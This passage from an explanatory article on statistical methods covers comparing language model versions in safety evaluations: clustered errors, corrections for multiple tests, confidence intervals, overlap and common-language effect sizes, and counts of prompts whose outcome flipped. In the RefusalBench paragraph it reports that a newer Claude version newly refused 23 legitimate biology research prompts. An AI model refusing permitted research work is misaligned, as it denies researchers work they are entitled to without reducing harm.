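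How much this mistake matters depends on how similar the responses to one prompt are. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for the "design effect", 1 + ρ(k − 1), where k is the average number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Gemini models flatter or agree with users, applies this correction to its own 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, which had a correlation of 0.171. The design effect was 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones and the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main differences between generations were large enough to remain significant when tested at the level of prompts.

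Averaging or taking a majority vote within each prompt avoids the problem. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent 141 biological research prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus, five times each. No prompt's majority outcome changed between versions 4.5 and 4.6. Version 4.7 newly refused 23 prompts and newly accepted none. These were refusals of legitimate research questions, so the change made the model less useful without making it better at catching harmful requests. The 23 prompts accounted for 112 changed trials, but counting each prompt once is enough. An exact test on 23 changes in one direction and none in the other gives a p-value of about 0.0000002.

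Repeated responses make each prompt's score more precise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten reduces the smallest difference an evaluator can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce randomness in the responses, because that changes the behaviour under study.

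Different prompts can also be related to each other. A multilingual mathematics benchmark has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages, and Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. For a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, it was about three times as large. A safety list that repeats a request in several languages, or wraps it in several jailbreaks, has the same structure. Miller's clustered standard error for a paired comparison is

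(1/n) × √[Σ over groups (sum of d within the group)²],

where d is the difference on one prompt minus the average difference. If all the prompts in a group change together, their deviations add up before squaring and the error grows. If they change independently, the deviations mostly cancel.

Chandrahas's library instead calculates the interval by drawing whole groups at random rather than single prompts. Both methods need a fair number of groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 for clustered errors and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

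### Testing many categories

Developers usually split their results by type of harm, and each category tested adds another chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed between versions, nine independent tests at the 5% threshold, one for each category in the GPT-5.5 table, have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result. With 16 tests, one for each policy area in Anthropic's table, the chance is 56%.

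The simplest way to correct for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *RefusalBench* compares three pairs of versions and so requires a p-value below 0.0167 for each. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next smallest by m − 1 and so on, and stops at the first product that is not below the threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more permissive because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, not the chance of any false alarm.

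Corrections for multiple comparisons make real regressions harder to detect. With the Bonferroni correction for nine categories, the rise from zero to 7.5% in extremism would need nine new failures instead of six to reach significance, and so 120 prompts instead of 80. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) compares different instructions on the same test items. GPT-6-Luna wrongly flagged 3 of 18 valid items with one set of instructions and 13 with another. All ten changes went in the same direction and the p-value was 0.002, but Holm's correction for 40 tests raised it to 0.072. The 95% interval for the increase ran from 28 to 72 percentage points, so dismissing the result as "not significant" would mean ignoring a very large effect.

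Evaluators can limit the loss by naming one main comparison in advance. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of overconfident medical answers, designated its overall paired difference as the confirmatory result. It corrected the tests for individual models and datasets with the Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg methods and labelled the other analyses secondary or exploratory. A safety team could similarly designate the total violation rate and perhaps one or two categories where any increase would be serious.

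Kübler and colleagues instead propose three ways to combine the categories into a single test:

- The pooled test adds up the new failures and new passes across all categories and applies the exact test to the totals. It is the most sensitive when a small deterioration affects many categories.
- The "max drop" test takes the category with the strongest evidence of deterioration and uses simulation to check how often chance alone would produce a category that bad. It works best when only one category has become worse.
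- Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the separate p-values, and its sensitivity lies between the other two.

The three tests can give very different p-values. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, the pooled p-value was 0.21 while the other two were about 0.014 and 0.013, which suggests a loss concentrated in a few tasks. A safety evaluation would probably show the same pattern when new failures on weapons coincide with new passes on harassment. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%. In principle, this rule could raise the false-alarm rate to 15%, although the rate usually stayed lower in their simulations.

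### Why the p-value needs an interval beside it

A p-value depends on both the size of the effect and the size of the sample, as defenders of testing accept. The following comparisons have the same proportions as Table 1 but different numbers of prompts.

| Prompts | Newly failing / newly passing | Rise (points) | Approximate 95% interval (points) | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
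| 200 | 3 / 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.63 |
| 2,000 | 30 / 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.002 |
| 20,000 | 300 / 100 | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | below 0.000000001 |

The rise is one point each time, but the p-value falls from non-significant to extremely small as the number of prompts grows. With 200 prompts, a report of "no significant regression" would be correct but almost useless, because the interval also includes a rise of three points. Even this interval is rough because only four prompts changed, as Bowyer and colleagues would warn. With 20,000 prompts, a rise far too small to matter could be highly statistically significant.

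The interval separates the two quantities. Kübler and colleagues publish the standard error of each difference for this reason, and note that a model which barely passes the test may still be slightly worse. They also accept that a model with a confirmed loss can be worth using if it brings enough other benefits. A test can't settle that trade-off, and an interval can only do so if someone has decided how large a worsening is acceptable.

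Chandrahas's library prints an interval with every paired test, and some researchers already report comparisons of successive models this way. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the same prediction items and reports an improvement of 3.9 points (95% interval 2.0 to 5.9, McNemar p = 0.00006). The equivalent report for Table 1 would be that the violation rate rose by 1.0 point (95% interval 0.4 to 1.6, exact McNemar p = 0.002), with 30 of the 2,000 prompts newly failing and 10 newly passing.

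Outsiders can't run a paired test when only total scores are published. Chandrahas therefore had to use an unpaired test when he reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After he corrected for all 36 possible comparisons between models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. A paired test might have found some of those gaps significant.

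Developers have good reasons not to publish dangerous prompts and responses, but they don't need to. Miller recommends publishing the correlation between the two models' scores, from which a reader can recover the paired standard error:

√(SE_old² + SE_new² − 2 × SE_old × SE_new × correlation).

The correlation is about 0.60 in Table 1 and slightly below zero in Table 2. If a system card already gives both violation rates and the number of prompts, adding the correlation would let readers tell the two cases apart.

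## The case for the overlap coefficient and the common-language effect size

A confidence interval expresses a change in the units of the score. That suits violation rates, because most readers know what a percentage point is. Severity grades are harder to interpret. If average severity rises by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 0.4, few people outside the evaluation team will know whether the increase is large. That depends on how much scores vary between responses and whether the step from 1 to 2 is as serious as the step from 6 to 7.

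The overlap coefficient (OVL) and the common-language effect size (CL) have no units. Their advocates argue that a non-statistician can repeat either figure in a sentence, and that neither moves towards "significance" just because the evaluator collected more data. Neither measure depends on the spacing between grades, so relabelling grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 0, 1, 10 and 100 changes the average a lot but leaves OVL and CL unchanged.

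### The overlap coefficient

Draw each version's scores as a curve whose height shows how common each score is and whose total area is 1. OVL is the area that lies under both curves:

OVL = ∫ min[f_old(x), f_new(x)] dx.

The formula takes the lower of the two curves at every score x, and the integral adds up the results. Pastore and Calcagnì (2019), in *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples*, trace the idea to Gini and Livada in 1943 and Weitzman in 1970. Weitzman used it to compare income distributions by race. In 1989 Inman and Bradley linked it to Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

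For severity grades, the integral becomes a sum. Suppose the two versions have these results on a set of difficult prompts:

| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| New version | 45% | 20% | 22% | 13% |
| Smaller share | 45% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The bottom row adds up to 95%, so OVL is 0.95. This means 5% of the new version's responses would have to change grade to reproduce the old distribution.

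OVL also measures how hard it is to tell the versions apart. If someone has to guess which version produced a single score, and both are equally likely, the best possible strategy has an error rate of OVL/2. Here that is 47.5%, barely better than the 50% from tossing a coin.

OVL is the same whichever version is safer. Swapping the two rows, so that the new version is the safer one, still gives 0.95. A developer who publishes OVL therefore has to state separately which version did better.

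"Overlap coefficient" is also the name of an unrelated measure for two sets, the number of items they share divided by the size of the smaller set. In Table 1, the versions share 30 failing prompts and the smaller set of failures has 40, so this coefficient is 0.75. In Tables 2 and 3 it is 0. It depends on which prompts each version fails, while OVL uses only the scores and not the prompts that produced them.

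Even for distributions, "overlap" can mean several things. *On Inference of Weitzman Overlapping Coefficient in Two Weibull Distributions* (2024) lists five overlapping coefficients, including Weitzman's, which is widely used. Matusita's, from 1955, is the area under the square root of the two curves' product. For two bell curves 0.2 standard deviations apart, Matusita's coefficient is 0.995 and Weitzman's is 0.92, so a report has to name the one it uses.

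### Estimating the overlap from data

With continuous scores, the evaluator must first turn each version's scores into a curve. Pastore and Calcagnì use kernel estimation, which places a small bell curve on every observed score and averages them. Their free software then compares the two curves at 1,024 points and adds up the area under whichever curve is lower at each point. The result depends partly on the width of the small bell curves, which the analyst chooses.

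A kernel estimate of the overlap coefficient (OVL) is useful because it doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve. In one of the paper's examples, 22 male and 59 female students had similar average exam marks (p = 0.34, Cohen's d = −0.24). A formula that assumes bell curves gives an OVL of about 0.91, but the kernel estimate is 0.66 because the distributions have different shapes. Comparing only the averages would have missed that difference. Some of the gap between the two estimates may be noise, though, since one group had only 22 marks.

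A more general problem for OVL is that random variation makes two samples look less alike, so the estimate tends to come out below 1 even if the versions are identical. If an evaluator drew two independent samples of 50 responses each from the old version in the severity table, the average OVL would be about 0.87, lower than the 0.95 between the old and new versions. With 2,000 responses in each sample, it would be about 0.98. The claim that OVL does not depend on sample size is true of the underlying quantity, but the usual estimate rises as the evaluator collects more data.

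It is also not obvious what counts as a low OVL, and even the measure's advocates can misread one. In another example, Pastore and Calcagnì compare two simulated groups with p = 0.03 and a Cohen's d of 0.59. They estimate an OVL of 0.64 and conclude that the groups are less different than they appeared. But two bell curves with equal spread and a d of 0.59 have an OVL of 0.77, so an OVL of 0.64 indicates a larger difference than d did.

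### The common-language effect size

In 1992 the psychologists McGraw and Wong proposed describing a difference between two groups as the probability that a random member of one scores higher than a random member of the other. Wolfe and Hogg had recommended the same probability in 1971, but McGraw and Wong named it "common language".

*CL*, a teaching note by Wuensch (2015), works through their example of height. Young American men averaged 69.7 inches with a standard deviation of 2.8, and women averaged 64.3 inches with a standard deviation of 2.6. The difference of 5.4 inches, divided by √(2.8² + 2.6²), is 1.41, and 92% of a standard bell curve lies below 1.41. A randomly chosen man is therefore taller than a randomly chosen woman 92% of the time. Cohen's d for the same data is 2.0, which most people would need explained before they could use it. Wuensch reserves judgement on whether lay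 readers find the probability easier to understand.

McGraw and Wong's calculation assumes bell curves and no ties, neither of which fits severity grades. In 2000 Vargha and Delaney introduced a version that simply counts pairs:

CL = [number of pairs with new > old + ½ × number of tied pairs] / (n_new × n_old).

Ruscio and Gera (2013), in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator*, illustrate this with two groups, one with scores of 2, 3 and 4 and the other with scores of 1, 2 and 3. The first group's score is higher in six of the nine possible pairs, tied in two and lower in one, so CL is (6 + 1)/9 = 0.78. In the severity table above, CL is 0.53 because a random response from the new version is more severe than one from the old version 37% of the time and equally severe 32% of the time.

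The Mann–Whitney test, a standard significance test for whether one group tends to score higher than another, uses the same count. Its statistic U is the numerator of CL, so an evaluator who has run the test can divide U by the number of pairs to get CL. Cliff's delta, another common effect size, is the share of pairs won minus the share lost, or 2CL − 1. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when CL is 0.5.

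The common-language effect size (CL) works even when scores bunch at one end of a scale. Ruscio and Gera reanalysed a survey in which 516 people rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to accept an offer of casual sex from a stranger. Among women, 82% chose the lowest answer, much as most responses in a safety test receive the lowest severity grade. CL was 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 0.85. A randomly chosen man therefore gave a higher answer than a randomly chosen woman 82% of the time, counting ties as half.

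Ruscio and Gera also describe a weighted version, in which each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two members' weights. They use it to correct a telephone survey whose mix of political parties differed from the national one. A safety team could use the same method to give more weight to the kinds of requests users send most often.

In another of their examples, a study of 2,611 people in seven age groups, reported pride rose steadily with age. The average CL between neighbouring age groups was only 0.53, but between the youngest and the oldest it was 0.66. Successive model versions could drift in the same way. If each update made severity scores worse by 0.2 standard deviations, the CL between consecutive versions would be about 0.56, but between the first version and the one five updates later it would be 0.76.

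### Why advocates might want both

CL shows which version tends to score higher, which OVL does not, but it can miss changes in spread. Suppose both versions have normally distributed severity scores with the same average, and the new version's standard deviation is twice as large. CL is exactly 0.5, and a test of the averages would find no difference, but OVL is 0.68. The wider spread matters for safety because 15.9% of the new version's scores are more than two of the old version's standard deviations above the average, compared with 2.3% of the old version's scores.

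Medical statisticians disagree about how much OVL adds when doctors use a test score to separate diseased from healthy patients. Martínez-Camblor (2023), in *About the use of the overlap coefficient in the binary classification context*, argues that it adds no information there. Alcaraz-Peñalba, Franco-Pereira and Pardo (2026), in *Generalized confidence intervals for the covariate-specific overlap coefficient*, compare it with the Youden index, which measures how well the best single cutoff separates the groups. If the two groups' curves cross only once, the index equals 1 − OVL, so the two figures are interchangeable. If they cross more than once, OVL can be more informative. In the example with unequal spread, the curves cross twice, and the Youden index is 0.16, half of the 0.32 given by 1 − OVL.

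### A graded example with 2,000 scores per version

The case for both figures is strongest when a large evaluation finds a modest change. Suppose severity scores follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation for both versions, and the new version's average is 0.2 standard deviations worse. With 2,000 independent scores from each version, the standard error of the difference is √(2/2,000), or 0.032 standard deviations. The difference is therefore 6.3 standard errors, and the p-value is below one in a billion.

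Both effect sizes can be calculated from Cohen's d, which is 0.2 here. The notation Φ(z) means the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

- The two curves cross halfway between the averages, at a distance of d/2 from each. The shared area consists of one tail of each curve beyond that point, so OVL = 2Φ(−d/2), where d is the size of the difference regardless of direction. For d = 0.2, this is 0.92.
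- The difference between two random scores has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that it is positive is CL = Φ(d/√2), which is 0.556.

The next table shows what happens if the observed d stays at 0.2 and only the number of scores changes.

| Scores per version | Two-sided p-value | OVL (95% interval) | CL (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.92 (0.77 to 1.00) | 0.556 (0.446 to 0.662) |
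| 200 | 0.046 | 0.92 (0.84 to 1.00) | 0.556 (0.501 to 0.610) |
| 2,000 | 0.0000000003 | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.94) | 0.556 (0.539 to 0.574) |
| 20,000 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ | 0.92 (0.91 to 0.93) | 0.556 (0.551 to 0.562) |

In the third row, the new version's response is the more severe one in about 56 of every 100 random pairs, where 50 would mean no difference. This CL gives a better idea of the typical response than the p-value does. A manager who saw only the p-value might think the new version was dramatically worse.

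OVL and CL can also be too reassuring, because they describe the whole distribution, and most of it consists of responses that raise no concern. If 2.0% of the old version's scores exceed the cutoff for a violation, the same shift of 0.2 standard deviations puts 3.2% of the new version's scores over it, a slightly larger rise than the one in Table 1.

Each interval in the table was calculated by finding an interval for d and converting its two ends with the formulas. That works only if the scores are roughly bell-shaped with equal spread. For CL in general, Ruscio and Gera recommend the bootstrap, which means drawing new samples at random from the observed scores, with replacement, and recalculating CL each time. They repeat this 1,999 times and take the middle 95% of the results, with an adjustment for bias and skew. This method did well in an earlier comparison of nine formulas and three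 kinds of bootstrap.

To get an interval for OVL, Alcaraz-Peñalba and colleagues simulate many plausible values of the two averages and standard deviations, calculate OVL for each set, and take the middle 95% of the results. Their method assumes that the scores follow bell curves, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, and allows for different spreads. A bootstrap interval for OVL is a poor way to check whether anything changed, because noise pushes the estimates below 1 even when the versions are identical. The evaluator can instead check whether the interval for CL includes 0.5.

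### Printing an effect size beside a test

Machine-learning researchers have published figures of this kind for some years. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting a "probability of improvement" in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error and results can vary widely between training runs. The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of another on a randomly chosen task, which is CL averaged over tasks.

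*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a software engineering paper, sets out the most explicit recent standard. Under this standard, comparisons between language models that write code report at least the estimated difference, its confidence interval, the test and its p-value, and an effect size. For independent samples, the defaults are the Mann–Whitney test, Cliff's delta and a bootstrap interval. For graded results on the same problems, Ortin uses a paired test and a paired effect size, and the bootstrap resamples whole pairs. For paired pass-or-fail results, Ortin leaves the choice of test to the evaluator.

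Ortin tried this on two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each model ran through the whole set until its average success rate was precise enough, which took 30 runs for Gemini and 67 for Qwen. Gemini averaged 93.4% and Qwen 82.4%, a difference of 11.0 points with a 95% interval from 10.3 to 11.6. Gemini's lowest score was above Qwen's highest, so Gemini scored higher in all 2,010 possible pairs of runs and Cliff's delta was 1.0, the maximum.

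That maximum is for complete runs. For single solutions, Cliff's delta would be only 0.11, the difference between the success rates. Averaging over 164 problems removes most of the variation within each model, and a longer benchmark would remove more. Ortin's delta therefore depends on the number of problems in each run, though not on the number of runs. A developer could make a small change in safety look like complete separation by comparing averages over enough prompts, so the report has to specify whether the "random score" is for a response, a prompt or a whole run.

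Conventional labels for effect sizes don't determine whether an effect is large. Ortin gives thresholds for Cliff's delta of about 0.147 for a small effect, 0.33 for medium and 0.474 for large, but warns that practical importance depends on the application. In the graded example, Cliff's delta is 0.11, which is below the threshold for "small". Cohen's d for the same data is 0.2, which is just large enough to be "small" by convention.

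Some studies of model safety already report effect sizes, though not always these two. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026) compares graded safety scores on 300 medical queries, using paired tests with Cohen's d and bootstrap intervals. Wuensch's conversion table gives a CL of 56% for a d of 0.2 and 64% for a d of 0.5, so a study that reports d can easily add CL if its scores are roughly normally distributed.

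*Think Before You Code* (2026), a study of ways to make models write safer code, shows why a second figure is useful alongside the p-value. After correction for multiple tests, 258 of its 288 comparisons were significant. With so many significant results, p-value thresholds don't help readers find the comparisons that matter most. The study describes the safety gains over three of the alternative methods as medium to large, and gives the individual effect sizes in its supplementary files.

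### Demidenko's proposal to replace the p-value

All of these studies report the effect size alongside a significance test. *The p-Value You Can’t Buy* (Demidenko, 2016) instead proposes replacing the p-value with the common-language effect size, under the name "D-value".

Demidenko's main example is a trial of a weight-loss drug with 10,000 people in each group. The groups' average weights are 249 and 250 pounds, with a standard deviation of 20 pounds. The one-sided p-value is 0.0002, but Demidenko doubts that anybody would buy a drug to lose one pound. In real data on 47,383 breast cancer patients, age, cancer stage and surgery were all significant predictors of travel time to a cancer center, but together they explained about 0.14% of its variation.

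Demidenko locates the fault in the comparison of averages, whose standard error shrinks as the sample grows. The one-sided p-value for a reduction in weight is

p = Φ(−(difference / (SD × √2)) × √n),

and the D-value is the same expression with n = 1. For the weight-loss drug it is 0.486, the probability that a random person from the drug group is heavier than a random person from the placebo group. A useless drug would give 0.5.

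The argument is sound up to this point. Demidenko then claims that the D-value is "the proportion of patients who get worse after the treatment" and therefore suits decisions about individuals. If that were true, CL would be ideal for a release decision, because it would give the share of prompts on which the new version is worse.

Greenland, Fay and colleagues (2020), in *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine*, show that the D-value is not the proportion of people harmed by the drug. The D-value compares two different people, one from each group, whereas the proportion harmed compares each person's outcome under the drug with the same person's outcome under the placebo. If the drug made everyone exactly one pound lighter, the D-value would still be 0.486, even though nobody would have got worse.

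In the graded example, CL can understate the share of prompts that got worse. If the new version is 0.2 standard deviations worse on every prompt, that share is 100%, but CL is only 0.556. For bell-shaped scores, the two are equal only if a prompt's score under one version is unrelated to its score under the other. Greenland and colleagues consider such independence untenable for patients, who keep the same age, sex and genes whichever treatment they receive. It is just as implausible for prompts, because some are hard for both versions.

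The two figures can even point in opposite directions, a result known as Hand's paradox. The numbers that Greenland and colleagues use to illustrate it can stand for severity scores on three prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| New version | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The new version is worse on two of the three prompts. But the new score is higher in only three of the nine possible pairs of an old and a new score, so CL is 0.33 and the new version looks safer, because one large improvement outweighs two small deteriorations. For bell-shaped scores with equal spread, CL can disagree with the prompt-by-prompt comparison in this way whenever it lies between 0.17 and 0.83, which would include almost any comparison between successive versions.

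In a typical drug trial, researchers can't observe the proportion of patients harmed, because each patient receives only one treatment. Evaluators of language models can run both versions on every prompt and count the prompts on which the newer version does worse. This removes the main practical reason for relying on a statistic that ignores how the results are paired.

CL has a correct interpretation that holds however the two versions are related. Greenland and colleagues cite a proof that, when the scores from both versions are ranked together, the average change in a prompt's rank from the old version to the new one equals CL − ½. In the graded example, prompts become more severe by an average of 5.6 percentile points. This interpretation is less simple than the sentence that made CL attractive.

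Greenland and colleagues also reject Demidenko's suggestion that the D-value would help with unreproducible research, because researchers can pick the most flattering subgroup or analysis with any measure, and true effects differ between populations. They blame much of the apparent failure to replicate on the habit of sorting results into significant and non-significant at a threshold such as 5%, and recommend reporting exact p-values for several possible effect sizes.

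A D-value reported without an interval doesn't show how precise the estimate is, as another of Demidenko's examples illustrates. A cancer treatment raises median survival in mice from 10 to 15 days, with a standard deviation of 6 days. The one-sided p-value is 0.06 with 7 mice in each group and 0.014 with 14, which Demidenko presents as a way of reaching significance by adding mice. The D-value is 0.28 both times, but its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.57 with 7 mice per group and from 0.13 to 0.48 with 14. The smaller experiment is compatible with a treatment that shortens survival, and the larger one much less so. The extra mice therefore provided real information about the treatment's effect.

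## The case for reporting the share of prompts whose outcome changed

The argument for publishing the share of prompts whose outcome changed is that a model can start to fail on different prompts while its violation rate stays the same. Part of this share is the newly failing share, which is the proportion of prompts that get worse, as Demidenko wanted to measure for patients.

In Table 3, the extreme case, the violation rates are equal and the p-value is 1, so a developer could truthfully write in a system card that the test found no change in the violation rate. Yet the outcome changed on 5% of the prompts, and on 50 of them the new version gives a harmful response where the old one didn't. A release team that saw only the rates and the p-value would have no particular reason to read those 50 responses.

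### From negative flips to flips

When engineers update ordinary software, they rerun each old test case, because a feature that has stopped working is a fault even if the program has improved overall. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, applied this standard to AI systems that advise people. In their experiment, online workers sorted objects with help from an AI adviser that was right 80% of the time, and learned from experience which objects it got wrong. Halfway through, some workers received an adviser that was right 85% of the time but made new mistakes. These workers then did worse than those who kept the original adviser, because they had to learn which objects the new one got wrong.

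In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues used the term "negative flips" for inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They compared two image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. Each was right on 78.3% of the images, but on 10.4% one was right and the other wrong. Because their accuracy was equal, replacing one with the other would have caused new errors on about half of those, or about 5.2% of all the images.

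New errors can also exceed the net improvement when the new model is better. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) replaced a small language model with a larger one to spot duplicate questions. Accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of the answers went from right to wrong, about eight times the net gain, so 3.17% must have gone from wrong to right.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* On a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. These figures include changes from one wrong answer to another, so they are only upper limits on the share of questions whose outcome switched between right and wrong. Between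 4.2% and 8.2% of questions went from right to wrong for GPT-4, and between 0.8% and about 14% did for GPT-3.5.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the word "flips" for changes in both directions. The paper examines quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Across six compression schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

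The two directions nearly balance even though a wrong answer to a four-option question has only one right option to move to. Dutta and colleagues traced this to the model's wrong answers, which were more often near-ties with another option and so were easier for compression to change. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, for example, compression changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. Failures are so rare in a safety test that the gap must be much bigger for the changes to balance. At the 2.5% violation rate in Table 3, a failing prompt has to be 39 times as likely to change as a passing one.

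Dutta and colleagues distinguish measures of capability, such as accuracy, from measures of distance, such as flips. A compressed model is meant to copy the original, so any distance counts against it. They also found that models with many flips wrote worse answers in open conversation, even when their benchmark accuracy had held up. Their argument applies only partly to updates, which are meant to change a model's behaviour, so a large distance may be what the developer wanted. A high share of changed outcomes is a reason to find out what changed, but it isn't evidence of harm.

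### Fifty compressed models

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, looked for hidden changes on a much larger scale. They compressed each of 10 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in five ways. All 60 versions, including the originals, answered the same set of about 85,000 questions from 13 social bias datasets, producing 5.1 million responses.

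Nine of the datasets offer a fixed list of answers. In one, which describes ambiguous situations, the correct option is always that the answer can't be determined. For these nine, Hua and colleagues recorded the option to which each model gave the highest probability. In the other four, the model writes freely, and a separate model, Llama Guard 3, labelled the text safe or unsafe. The models always chose the most likely next token, so none of the changes came from random sampling, which can make an unchanged model answer the same prompt differently.

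Hua and colleagues tested whether compression changed the aggregate score for each dataset and, where possible, for each category of bias, such as age or religion. They used a permutation test, much like the label-swapping test that Kübler and colleagues use for graded scores. Of the changes in aggregate scores, 17.8% were significant, and 11.4% remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Chance alone would produce about 5% before correction, so compression shifted some aggregate scores, improving them about as often as it worsened them.

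Even where the aggregate showed no significant change, 13% to 14% of responses flipped on two of the fixed-answer datasets, and 21% flipped on a dataset of multi-turn conversations. Responses the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as those it was confident about. Compression to 4 bits caused four to six times as many changes as compression to 8 bits. Larger models were no more stable than smaller ones.

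The aggregate also hid differences between social groups. In the dataset of ambiguous situations, biased answers to questions about short people fell by 14.1 percentage points in one compressed model, and biased answers to questions about men rose by 18.6 points in another. The study's introduction presents these extremes as a range within a single model, but they come from two versions of Qwen 2.5, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 0.5 billion.

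A fairer example is the 14-billion-parameter model alone. Averaged over its five compressed versions, biased answers fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 11.0 points for Nigerians (95% interval 6.0 to 16.5). Hua and colleagues picked these groups because their swings were the largest, and the most extreme of many estimates usually exaggerates the true effect. The Nigerian figure also comes from only 40 questions. Even so, its interval is far enough from zero that chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

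The direction of the changes matters. For men in the smallest model, compression changed 39.1% of responses from biased to unbiased or the reverse. The share of biased responses rose by a net 18.6 points, so 28.8% of responses became biased and 10.2% stopped being biased. Reporting only the net rise would understate the new failures by about a third.

Hua and colleagues warn that their automated grader was unreliable at detecting changes in free text. A graduate student labelled 400 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. When the grader labelled one response in a pair safe and the other unsafe, it was right 64% of the time overall, but only 40% to 55% of the time on some datasets. Hua and colleagues therefore treat the flip rates on those datasets as upper limits. The check did not include the conversation dataset behind the 21% figure. The 13% to 14% figure from the fixed-answer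 datasets is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on the grader.

Grader errors distort the changed share more than they distort the difference in violation rates. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently for each version. On 2,000 prompts that both versions handle safely, the results will show about 20 new failures and 20 new passes. These errors roughly cancel in the difference, but they add up to a changed share of 2%, as large as the changed share in Table 1. An evaluator should have people check the changed prompts, in both directions, before publishing the figure.

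### Why offsetting changes can matter

If all the prompts in Table 3 were equally harmful and equally common, the update would leave total harm unchanged. Real prompts differ, and the people affected by the new failures are usually not the people who benefit from the new passes. Suppose 12 of the 50 newly failing prompts concern self-harm, but only 2 of the newly passing ones do. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.013 for that category and 1 for the whole table. Users in distress would be worse off, and fewer violations about fraud or harassment would not help them.

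A test for each category can reveal this kind of shift, but only if the evaluator has defined the right category beforehand and it contains enough prompts. With nine categories, a Bonferroni correction would make a p-value of 0.013 non-significant. The list of changed prompts is useful even without predefined categories, because a reader may notice that the new failures share a language or style of request that nobody had thought to test separately.

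*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared models released in September 2026 with earlier ones from the same companies. Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate on the requirement that a model disclose its identity was 16.3 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7's. The study points out that a release can lower the overall violation rate and still get worse on a single requirement.

Offsetting changes also matter to people who have built something around the old version. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code and nothing else, 52% of the March version's answers ran without editing, compared with 10% of the June version's, which had formatting marks around the code. Once they removed the extra text, 70% of the June version's programs worked. The model had become better at programming but much less useful to anyone whose software ran its answers directly.

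Users adapt to a model's failures as well as its successes. In *MUSCLE*, a study of how to update language models without breaking what already works, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue that even a change from one wrong answer to another can be a problem, because people may have found ways to cope with the first. The same can happen with safety. Suppose a company that uses the old version in Table 3 has added a filter that blocks the 50 requests the model fails, so none of the violations reach users. After the update, the filter blocks 50 requests that the new version would handle safely, and all 50 new violations reach users. The model's violation rate is still 2.5%, but the product's rate has risen from zero to 2.5%.

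New failures can also be of a kind that the developer has never seen and nobody has prepared for. The team can't learn this from a count of changed prompts, but they can use the count to see how much there is to read. In Table 3, the outcome changed on 100 of the 2,000 prompts, and one person could read those 100 pairs of responses in a day or two.

### Splitting the share

Kübler and colleagues object to limits on the number of changed answers, and they are right when the changed share isn't split into fixes and new failures. That share is 5% in both Table 2 and Table 3, although the violation rate rises by one percentage point in one and stays level in the other. It would also be 5% for an update that fixed 100 old failures and introduced no new ones. A 4% limit would block that update but allow an exact copy of a dangerous old version.

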